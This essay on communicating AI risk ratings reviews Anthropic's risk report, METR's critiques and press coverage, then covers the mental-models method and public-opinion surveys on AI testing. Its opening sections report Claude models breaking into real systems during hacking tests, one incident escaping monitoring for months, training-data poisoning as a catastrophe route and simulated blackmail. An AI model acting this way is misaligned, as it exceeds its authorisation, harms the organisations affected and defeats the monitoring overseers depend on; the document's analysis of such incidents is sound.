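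In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz assesses the argument claim by claim. He writes a widely read newsletter on AI and often criticizes the company, but he thinks the first claim is probably true for now. He is less convinced that context-dependent misalignment is the lesser worry, since the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. He also rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, the company would have failed to notice it, and he doubts that people can guard well against something they haven't noticed. Anthropic also considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and argues that these are enough to cover the risk. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but thinks that ruling out eight foreseen routes does little to rule out an unforeseen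 one.

### Why "very low" became "low"

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a risk rating of "very low" for the routes it had considered, but chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less confident in its argument.

This is reasonable, because a larger chance of error in the argument means a larger total risk, as in Ord and colleagues' formula. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating for this reason. He adds that the report separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so he thinks "low" was the minimum anyway. But the public can't tell from a single word whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less sure about them. The February phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" stated the risk and the uncertainty separately. A fair summary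 of the August change would be: "Anthropic has raised its rating from 'very low' to 'low'. It says its arguments still support 'very low', but recent incidents have made it less sure of them."

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation during tests of hacking ability. An outside company had set up the tests wrongly and left the models connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards.

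On 4 August, ten days before the risk report came out, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not yet studied the records of those runs when it published its new rating.

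Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having an AI search about 141,000 test records. In a letter published by his office, Congressman Greg Casar asked the company whether it could confirm that there were no others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later explained that the first search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

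The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose risk Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible" the following month. Anthropic didn't find the incident until August, so it could not consider it in the February rating. The late discovery also weakens one of the August arguments, that a model attempting serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt and staff would then step in. Mowshowitz objects that nobody noticed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to go back and look.

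### What METR agreed with and what it didn't

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. It has often accepted a rating while criticising the argument for it, and a short summary can easily leave out either the acceptance or the criticism.

In March 2026, METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

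In a May review, METR (2026) went further and found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

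Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. A spokesperson could truthfully say that "independent reviewers agree that the risk is very low", and a critic could truthfully say that "independent reviewers found that the report doesn't support its conclusion". But the spokesperson would be leaving out the main finding, and the critic would be leaving out that the reviewers agreed with the rating. A fair version includes both: "The reviewers agree that the risk is very low, but they say the company's report doesn't show it."

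The August report led to a different disagreement, about Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In the public report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

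METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was literally correct if the true figure was 1.97, but it didn't show how close the company was to its own limit, or that it might have passed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own estimate for the overall pace of progress was about double the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, "not yet" sounds much more certain than the evidence allows. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as thinking that the threshold had been crossed.

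### What the headlines kept

The most prominent story about the August report was Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The article gives the old and new ratings, reports that the risk of the most serious harms is still low, and mentions the incidents. It leaves out that the company thought its arguments still supported "very low". Someone who saw only the headline would learn that risks were rising but not that they had risen from "very low" to "low".

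In the article, Anthropic says that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The same reader might also conclude that the company was holding Model 2 back because it was dangerous, which Mowshowitz thinks is one of several plausible reasons. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in an incident database, says in a summary labelled "AI generated" that the company will not release Model 2 "due to increased concerns".

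SiliconANGLE got the subject of the rating wrong. It reported that the increase applied to "Threat Model 2", which it said covered "smaller hazards" rather than catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. In Anthropic's report, misalignment is threat model 1, and it is listed because it could lead to a catastrophe. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the mistake three days later, crediting SiliconANGLE. Its readers would have thought that the company had become slightly more worried about a minor problem. Both outlets quoted the "low" rating accurately, but it was no use to readers who had been told it applied to a different risk.

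Other outlets found different stories in the same 186 pages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* leads with a lapse that lasted eleven months. Its headline is more concrete than a change from one vague phrase to another, though readers can't learn from it how much danger the lapse created. A Benzinga story on Webull focused on automated research and was unusually careful about confidence. It said the company rated this risk "low" but was less sure than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. That rating had also risen, from "very low" in February.

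Coverage of the February rating had been no better. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* includes the phrase "very low but not negligible" only in the body of the story. Someone who read only the headline could easily think the model had been caught making weapons. In November, when METR published its findings on the pace of research, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed them up as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is METR's central estimate without its range.

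These examples suggest that a summary needs to give a rating, its subject, its previous value and the reason for the change in the same sentence, because a reporter or an editor may keep only one. They don't show how often the press gets such reports wrong, or what readers took from them.

### How far one incident should move a rating

The break-ins should change the estimate of the risk even though no catastrophe happened, but they don't prove that "low" was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why. The figures here are invented because Anthropic's phrases have no published numbers.

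Suppose there are only two possibilities. If the rating is sound, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If the rating is badly wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. Before the incident, the assessors are 95% sure that the rating is sound, so the odds in its favour are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700.

Then a model breaks into a real computer during a badly configured test. The question is how much more likely this was if the rating is wrong than if it is sound. Suppose the chance of at least one such incident that year was 80% if the rating is wrong, and 40% even if it is sound, because the company runs so many tests and already knew that its models pursue narrow tasks too hard. The incident was twice as likely under the worse possibility, so the odds in favour of the rating halve:

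19 to 1 becomes 9.5 to 1

The incident has raised the chance that the rating is wrong from 5% to about 9.5%, and the overall risk from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 960. This three-quarters increase in risk is a good reason to review the rating, but the rating is still much more likely to be sound than wrong.

The answer depends heavily on the 40%. If a sound rating had meant only a 5% chance of such an incident, the same break-in would raise the chance that the rating is wrong to about 46%, and the overall risk to about 1 in 220. So people who disagree about an incident should ask how surprising it would be if the company's rating were right. In the real cases, the break-ins may not have been very surprising, given an open internet connection, no safeguards and faults that Anthropic had already described. But one of them went unnoticed for months, which is harder to reconcile with an argument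 that relies on monitoring.

It would also be a mistake to count each run as new evidence. The nine bad runs in the British test involved one model and one hacking challenge, so most of them repeat what the first one showed. Halving the odds that the rating is right once for each run would make it 96% likely that the rating is wrong, which overstates the evidence. The four incidents that Anthropic found also had a common cause, since the same outside company had built all the tests.

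By the same calculation, a year without an incident would cut the chance that the rating is wrong from 5% to 1.7%. This is why METR could take some comfort from the lack of known incidents in Claude Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use. But the calculation assumes that someone would notice an incident. If the company notices one in only half of the years when one happens, a year with no known incident cuts the chance only to 3.8%.

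None of this can prove a rating like "low" right or wrong. Even if the risk is only 1 in 10,000 a year, a break-in or a catastrophe could still happen, though a catastrophe would be very strong evidence against that figure. A number at least lets people work out which events would be surprising and by how much, whereas a company that says only "low" can keep saying it after almost any incident, and nobody can show that it is mistaken. A spokesperson without a number could say, "These incidents make it more likely that we have underestimated the risk, so we have raised our rating, though they don't prove that the risk is high."

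## Finding out what people need to know that they do not know

A spokesperson can describe a risk rating accurately without knowing how listeners will interpret it. A listener who assumes that a government agency approved the AI model may take "the risk is low" as official confirmation, while one who thinks AI companies always say such things may ignore it. Both are using a mental model, the set of beliefs a person uses to reason about how a risk arises and how people control it.

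The mental models method is a procedure for finding out what people already believe about a risk before writing anything for them. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. Much of their early work was on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their handbook, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell people, then ask for approval of the draft from colleagues who may know little about the audience. If readers miss the point, the communicators may blame the readers.

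Even specialists in risk communication can be bad at predicting how readers will react. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, describes a manual that three leading experts wrote for managers of chemical plants, with 14 sample texts showing good and bad ways to compare risks. When researchers asked several groups of Americans to rank the texts, their judgments of which texts were acceptable did not correlate with the manual's predictions.

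### Drawing what the experts know

The method starts with an expert model, a diagram of the factors that specialists think determine a risk. It is usually an influence diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. In a simple diagram for radon, arrows run from the amount of gas in the soil and the cracks in the basement to the radon level in the house, and from that level to the chance of lung cancer, which also depends on smoking. Repairs affect the radon level, and a household's decision to make them depends on whether it has tested for the gas.

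Researchers build the diagram from published studies and the advice of specialists. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, recommend first asking members of the audience about their goals and options, so that the diagram covers the decisions they face. According to *Mental Models Interviews*, another chapter of the handbook, the diagram has to be nearly complete before anyone plans the interviews, because it guides which topics the interviewers cover.

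This step assumes the experts are right, which is awkward when AI experts disagree. For example, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from pervasive misalignment, and Mowshowitz doesn't. If either of them drew the diagram alone, the other's view would count as a misconception. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, say that on contested topics the panel must include experts with opposing views. They would also keep each expert's answers confidential, so that nobody has to worry about disagreeing with colleagues or an employer.

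For AI, it would also help to mark the disputed arrows and to count a lay belief as an error only if experts on every side reject it. "A clean test proves that a model can't fail" would be an error by that standard, but "the safeguards probably wouldn't work" would not.

Interviews can also show that the experts left something out. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study of why farmers in Kenya rejected dipping poultry carcasses in disinfectant, which could have reduced food poisoning. The experts hadn't known that shoppers avoided treated carcasses because they feared the disinfectant. When this happens, the researchers add the missing factor to the expert model.

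### Interviewing people without teaching them

The interviewer starts with a general request, such as "Tell me about radon," and then follows up by repeating the interviewee's words: "You said that radon comes in through the basement. Would you tell me more about that?" Once the interviewee has nothing to add, the interviewer asks about parts of the diagram that haven't come up, such as how the gas causes harm.

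Interviewers ask specific questions last because those questions give information away. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) gives an example from a study of smart electricity meters. When interviewers asked only what people had heard about the meters, people said they expected advice on saving electricity with each appliance. But the utilities wanted to track when people used electricity and charge more for it at peak hours. Mentioning this at the start would have corrected the misunderstanding before the interviewers could record it.

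Experts find it hard to interview people about a risk without teaching them about it. The radon team first sent engineering students to interview their friends, who soon realised that the students knew a lot about radon and began questioning them instead. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained her to supply no new information. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom also advise against using focus groups to find out what people believe, because people in groups tend to hold back beliefs that the others don't share.

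About 20 to 30 interviews are usually enough to find the common beliefs. By the calculation behind the rule of three, if a share p of the audience would mention a certain belief, the chance of hearing it at least once in n interviews with randomly chosen people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of people would mention a belief, the chance that at least one interviewee mentions it is 88% with 20 interviews and 96% with 30. If a third of people would mention it, the chance is 98% with ten interviews.

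Researchers' experience agrees with the formula. Granger Morgan reports that very few new ideas come up after about 20 interviews, and Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom think that 10 to 15 are often enough. Extra interviews are useful because people don't mention everything they believe. If 10% of people hold a belief but only half of them bring it up, the chance of hearing it at least once is 64% with 20 interviews and 79% with 30. Interviewees are also rarely a random sample, so researchers look for people from varied backgrounds.

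### Coding the answers and counting the beliefs

Two people then code each transcript separately. They mark which of the diagram's factors and arrows the interviewee mentioned or left out and which statements look mistaken, and they add codes for ideas that aren't in the diagram. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom consider 70% agreement between coders relatively good for a complex scheme. The researchers can merge codes that are too similar to tell apart.

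The interviews show which beliefs exist but are too few to show how common they are. If a third of the public holds a belief, 3 to 11 people in a sample of 20 might hold it. In an early interview about power lines, one person said that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the lines and gets onto people. The researchers thought they had a serious problem, but later studies showed that few people believed this. In a study of HIV, by contrast, a few interviewees had wrong ideas about how to use condoms, and a survey showed that these ideas were common even among otherwise knowledgeable people. It also showed that those who held them were more likely to have unsafe sex.

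The next step is therefore to give a questionnaire to a larger sample. If a third of people hold a belief, a random sample of 177 gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 3. The Carnegie Mellon team's questionnaire on climate change had 177 respondents, but they were well-educated volunteers, so the true error for the general public could be larger.

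Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend true-or-false statements in the interviewees' own words. After each one, respondents say how sure they are of their answer, from 50% (just guessing) to 100% (certain). Wrong beliefs held confidently and correct beliefs held with doubt both need attention. A "don't know" option tends to hide weakly held beliefs that may still affect what people do. Researchers should give respondents the right answers at the end, because people who have read a false statement several times may later remember it as true.

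### Ranking the gaps

The questionnaire usually turns up more gaps and errors than a short text can deal with. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, a later chapter of the handbook, would ideally rank them by how many people's decisions would change if they learned the missing fact. For one fact, the calculation is:

share of the audience whose decision changes = share who don't know the fact × share of those who would decide differently if they did

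Writers can leave out a fact that would change nobody's decision, even if hardly anyone knows it. They can also leave out an important fact that everyone knows, unless the text is harder to follow without it. The questionnaire shows what share of people already know a fact. To estimate what share would decide differently if they knew it, researchers can tell the fact to a random half of their respondents and compare the two halves' decisions. Without such an experiment, they have to use their judgment.

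A company could misuse this ranking. If voters are deciding on rules for AI, for example, its staff could choose only the facts that move people towards the company's position. To rank the facts honestly, they would have to count changes of mind in both directions.

### What the radon studies found

In 1986, the US Environmental Protection Agency mailed out hundreds of thousands of copies of a new guide to radon, which told householders to test their homes. Morgan's team found that about a third of Americans believed radon contaminates a house permanently and that nobody can do anything about it. The belief was wrong but sensible, since people had heard of long-lived radioactive waste and of pesticides that stay in the soil. Nobody had told them that radon's decay products have very short half-lives, so the contamination doesn't last once a household stops more gas from getting in.

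For people who held this belief, the official advice was a reason not to test. They expected a bad result to leave them with a problem they couldn't fix and a moral dilemma if they ever wanted to sell the house. If the people who received the guide were typical, about 100,000 of every 300,000 copies went to someone who believed this. The agency didn't know about the belief when it wrote the first edition. The Carnegie Mellon team briefed the agency before the second edition, which Morgan calls much improved.

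In *Designing Risk Communications* (1994), Atman, Bostrom and colleagues used the method to design two radon brochures. According to a review of the method's record, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, the team compared the structure of its brochures with that of seven others and judged its own better every time. This is weak evidence on its own, because the team used its own approach to define good structure.

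In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared the team's two brochures with the agency's guide, assigning readers to brochures at random. Some readers thought aloud as they read. The researchers also used problem-solving tasks and a true-or-false test with five possible answers, from "true" through "don't know" to "false". The review reports that, in this study and all the others with a comparison, the texts built with the method did at least as well as the alternatives on every measure. That result allows for ties, so it doesn't show how much readers gained from the extra work.

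### How well the method works elsewhere

The same review, which covers research up to February 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the method, but only 12 that tested a finished text. Eight of the 12 included some kind of control, and five reported assigning participants at random. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure, most often knowledge.

That good record may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers often wrote both the text and the knowledge test, so the questions could favour what their own text covered. One study avoided this problem by comparing a sexual health video made with the method to a book containing the same information. The young women who watched the video didn't know significantly more than those in the control groups. Six months later, however, women in the control groups were twice as likely to have been diagnosed with a sexually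 transmitted disease. A knowledge test alone would have missed the video's main benefit, though that benefit could have come partly from the video format.

Seven of the 12 studies involved at least one of the method's inventors, but the other five were about as positive. None of the 12 was about AI, and only four tested the text on the people it was meant for. The reviewers note that most studies didn't explain how the comparison text was developed, so a quicker method might work nearly as well.

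### An illustration with the pharmacy's AI assistant

*The diagram, questions, answers and figures below are an invented illustration, not research findings.*

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to explain its safety case to customers. They have to decide whether to check the assistant's answers with a pharmacist before taking a medicine. The expert model has six factors:

- **Ability** is how accurately the assistant answers, including when a customer misspells a drug's name.
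- **Access** is who can use it and what they ask. Together with ability, it determines how many dangerous answers the assistant writes.
- **Safeguards** are the filter and the pharmacists who take over the questions it holds back. They determine how many dangerous answers reach customers.
- **Detection** is whether the chain finds out about an answer that got through.
- **Response** is what the chain does next, such as warning the customer or correcting the filter. It depends on detection.
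- **Harm** depends on how many dangerous answers get through, whether customers follow them and how quickly the chain responds.

Tests belong on the diagram too, with arrows to ability and safeguards, because test results should change the assessors' predictions about both. There is no arrow directly from tests to harm, because testing makes customers safer only if someone acts on the results.

The interviewer could ask these questions, in this order:

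1. Tell me about getting advice on medicines from an AI assistant.
2. You mentioned [the interviewee's own words]. Can you tell me more about that?
3. Who might come to harm after using the assistant, if anyone, and how?
4. What, if anything, would stop a bad answer from reaching a customer?
5. Suppose a bad answer did get through. What do you think would happen next?
6. The company says it has tested the assistant. What does that tell you?

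The sixth question comes last because it brings up testing, which some people would never have mentioned. Suppose a customer has already answered the first question with "They tested it, so it is safe." The coders could mark the answer like this:

| Part of the answer | Code | What the interviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "They tested it" | Mentions testing, correctly | Who "they" are: the chain, the AI developer or a government agency |
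| "so it is safe" | Possible error: a clean test means no risk | Whether "safe" means no dangerous answers or few enough |
| Nothing about access, safeguards, detection or response | Not mentioned so far | Whether these come up in questions 3 to 5; only then do they count as gaps |

The answer to the follow-up question can change the coding. If the customer adds, "Well, nothing is perfect, but they'd have caught anything serious," the coders should replace the error about zero risk with a belief that tests catch all serious faults. If the customer says, "The government wouldn't allow it otherwise," the belief is about official approval, and the chain needs to explain who checked the assistant. A leaflet about sample sizes would not help much with either belief.

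After the interviews, a questionnaire and a small experiment might produce this ranking:

| Gap or error | Customers who have it | Of those, how many would check more often if told | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know that nobody tested misspelled drug names | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Think that testing means there are no dangerous answers | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Think that a pharmacist reads every answer | 20% | 70% | 14% |
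| Don't know that the filter is a separate program | 95% | 1% | About 1% |

The chain should start with the misspelled names. Explaining the filter would hardly change what customers do, even though almost nobody understands it. The shares in the last column can't be added together because the same customer can have several gaps.

### Keeping up with new models

Interviews last 30 to 90 minutes each, according to Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, so 25 of them take 12.5 to 37.5 hours, not counting transcription and coding. A team that started again for every new model would not have time to finish.

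The team doesn't need to start again with each new model. When the pharmacy switches models in spring, the accuracy figures will change, but the six factors will still apply and many customers will probably still think that testing makes the assistant safe. The team can reuse the interviews, update the facts and repeat a few survey questions to see whether beliefs have changed. It would need new interviews if the assistant began doing something different, such as ordering medicines on its own. Existing surveys of beliefs about AI can also reduce the work.

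Researchers sometimes use a shorter version of this method. *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction* used interviews with 10 conservation scientists, focus groups with 32 graduate students and pilot surveys with 79 UK residents before the questionnaire was finalised. But focus groups may miss beliefs that people are embarrassed to share, and graduate students may not have the misunderstandings that matter most in other groups.

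*The Limits of Science Communication?* (2023), a published reply to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, raises a related doubt about whether such close contact with an audience can be scaled up to the general public or to global risks. Researchers can use a few dozen interviews and a survey instead of interviewing the whole public. But the method works best for one audience with one decision to make, and the public statement about an AI model may have to serve users, voters and journalists at once. A team that can do only one round of research has to choose whose decision matters most.

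### Objections that aren't gaps in knowledge

Another of the pharmacy's customers might say, "I don't care how well it scores. I want a person to tell me which pills to take." This objection doesn't come from an error or a missing fact, so a team that compares every answer with the expert model could easily file it under "other" and forget it.

Critics call this way of thinking the deficit model, the view that people disagree with experts mainly because they know too little. Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environment department, complained in the early 1990s that people who studied public knowledge of hazards oversimplified what experts know and often dismissed the public's concerns. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also reject the deficit model. They argue that scientists often fail to understand the public and that the interviews are meant to correct this.

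Their answer works for the Kenyan shoppers, whose fear of the disinfectant explained something the experts had missed. It works less well for the customer who wants a person. Adding "wants a person" to the diagram might help the chain predict who will use the assistant, but it wouldn't show whether the chain should offer a person. More information may not settle such objections either. In a study of nuclear power in spacecraft, a brochure made with the mental models method did not change attitudes significantly more than the comparison text did.

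The coders should therefore keep a separate list of objections and give it to the people who run the service. A leaflet about failure rates would not address this customer's objection, but the chain could address it by keeping a pharmacist available by phone.

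## What people already believe about AI risk and safety testing

A team with no time for its own interviews can start from existing research. Researchers have often asked people whether AI worries them but rarely what they think a safety test shows, so evidence is scarcest on the beliefs that matter most for a safety case. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Germany.

### How far people think testing works

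The most direct evidence comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, in which Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed 815 American adults who had never studied computer science. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes people's views, and found that it hardly does. They also asked to what extent testing an AI system can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and prevent harm to people. Respondents could choose an answer on a scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", or say they were unsure.

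The participants then read seven or eight pages about AI and answered three new questions about whether testing can prevent harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Most read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. The rest read a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

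| What they read | People | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts (four versions combined) | 691 | 2.20 | 2.38 |
| Alarming texts | 95 | 2.17 | 1.85 |

The averages fit a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "to a moderate extent", better than a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "to a small extent". On the 1-to-5 scale, the same people would have been nearly neutral on whether AI can influence opinions or make humans too reliant on it, which is hard to believe.

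So the average participant thought that testing helps but guarantees nothing. Communicators shouldn't assume that most people take "tested" to mean "safe". Some may, because an average near the middle can come from a split between people who trust tests a lot and people who hardly trust them. The averages also combine three questions, so they don't show whether people trust tests more to find flaws than to stop hackers.

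The rise after the neutral texts is hard to interpret because the questions changed. Those texts may have made people more confident in testing, or people may think that tests are better at preventing false statements than hacking. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, since Hou and colleagues assigned the texts at random and everyone answered the same questions afterwards. The groups started almost level, and the readers of the alarming texts finished about half a point lower. A gap of half a point is what would result if half of those readers had moved down one step, for example from "moderate" to "small".

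The difference shows that a few pages can shift beliefs about testing, but nobody checked whether it lasted or which of the three alarming texts caused it. Newcomers may be the easiest to sway. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that a talk by Soares on AI and human extinction raised the risk estimates of 9 of the 15 listeners who had heard little about the subject, but of none of the 10 self-described experts.

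### The failures people think of

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each participant saw one of 24 short scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. Eight specialists had checked which type of failure each scenario illustrated. Half the participants read only how someone was using Waso, for example to find nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was.

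When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned made-up information. Anyone who uses a chatbot can run into both. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, uses that the developer hadn't expected, or failures that begin with the developer's choices, such as how it collected its training data or whether it told users what the model can't do.

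Many doubts about a safety case concern things users never see. The pharmacy's customers will easily imagine the assistant giving a wrong dose, but they are less likely to wonder whether anyone tested it with misspelled drug names, or whether the chain has changed the model since the tests.

But people may know about a failure and not mention it. Li and colleagues asked participants for one thing that could go wrong, and most people would name the most obvious one. Most scenarios also put the participant in the role of Waso's user, which may have kept them from thinking of users who mean harm. When participants read about failures caused by how people use AI, such as students handing in chatbot-written essays, they rated these failures as more likely than other kinds. So the study shows which failures people think of first, but it only suggests which ones they don't know about.

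The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Of the 960, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a national survey. Non-users brought up the collection of training data more often than users did, and one called generative AI "built on the theft of intellectual properties". A communicator who hears only from regular users could miss that objection.

The harms people thought of depended more on what the AI was used for than on the type of failure. In the recipe scenario, participants thought of bodily injury whether or not they had read that Waso suggested a cereal containing nuts. A scenario about trivia questions illustrated the same type of failure, but there they thought of wasted time and false beliefs. This suggests that "the assistant may get your dose wrong" will mean more to most people than "the model may make reasoning errors".

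### Where experts and the public differ

Brauner and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Each person rated 15 out of 71 statements about the next ten years, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the averages were:

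| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Brauner and colleagues then calculated how people's ratings of risk and benefit predict their overall verdict:

experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

The public gives more weight to risk than experts do. If two members of the public see the same benefit but one sees 10 points more risk, that person's verdict will be about 3.6 points lower. Among experts, the difference will be about 2 points. But both groups give benefits more weight than risks, about twice as much for the public and three times as much for experts.

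The public's verdict is worse than the experts' mainly because the public sees more risk and less benefit, not because the two groups weight risk and benefit differently. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives a verdict of about −20, the same as the public's own.

The study doesn't show that better information would close the gap between the public and the experts. Many of the statements they rated were speculative, and nobody has test results to settle them. The public rated "AI will destroy humanity" as more likely than the experts did, while the experts gave higher likelihood ratings to the statement that AI would favour certain groups of people. The experts were researchers from many parts of the field rather than people who assess safety cases, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

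Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts for *Reflection of Its Creators* and found that the two groups held similar views, expressed slightly differently. Both thought that AI reflects the values and biases of the people who make it, and both worried about its lack of transparency and about companies developing it for profit. Yet in a 2024 Pew survey, cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts and only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Both findings can be true, since people may share the same worries and still disagree about how things will turn out.

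The answers also depend on what people picture when they hear "AI". In October 2025, for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about determined their answers, but people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think about society. Either way, a company can tell little about how its users would vote on AI rules from how satisfied they are with its product.

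### Whom people want to test AI, and whom they trust

Americans strongly favour independent testing. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a representative 2025 Gallup poll in which 72% said that independent experts should test AI systems before release. Respondents could choose more than one tester, and 48% chose the government and 37% the company itself. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a June poll of 1,690 adults, reports that 89% would require independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The same share would require companies to publish their safety test results.

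These polls offered independent testing as an option. When Li and colleagues asked participants to say in their own words who should deal with the harms of AI, 48.9% named the government or regulators and 46.7% named AI companies, but few named auditors or oversight boards. So people like the idea of an independent tester but may not think of it themselves. The statement "METR reviewed the report" will mean little to them unless they are also told what METR is and who pays for its work.

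People may also support independent testing without trusting a particular tester. None of these polls measured whether people would believe METR or a government institute if it called a model safe.

Gallup (2026) and Bentley University found that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI. According to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, 31% in that poll had no trust in them at all. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have suggested for their own industry, 43% of respondents said the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% thought both motives were equally strong, and the rest weren't sure.

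Polls disagree about whether people trust the government more than AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives a net score, the share who trust an institution to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, and the federal government lower than either. But in the Verasight poll, 30% trusted the government more to decide whether a model was safe, and only 14% trusted Anthropic more. People may think the government would use AI badly and still want it to check the companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey, reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Official approval may therefore reassure different people depending on which party is in power.

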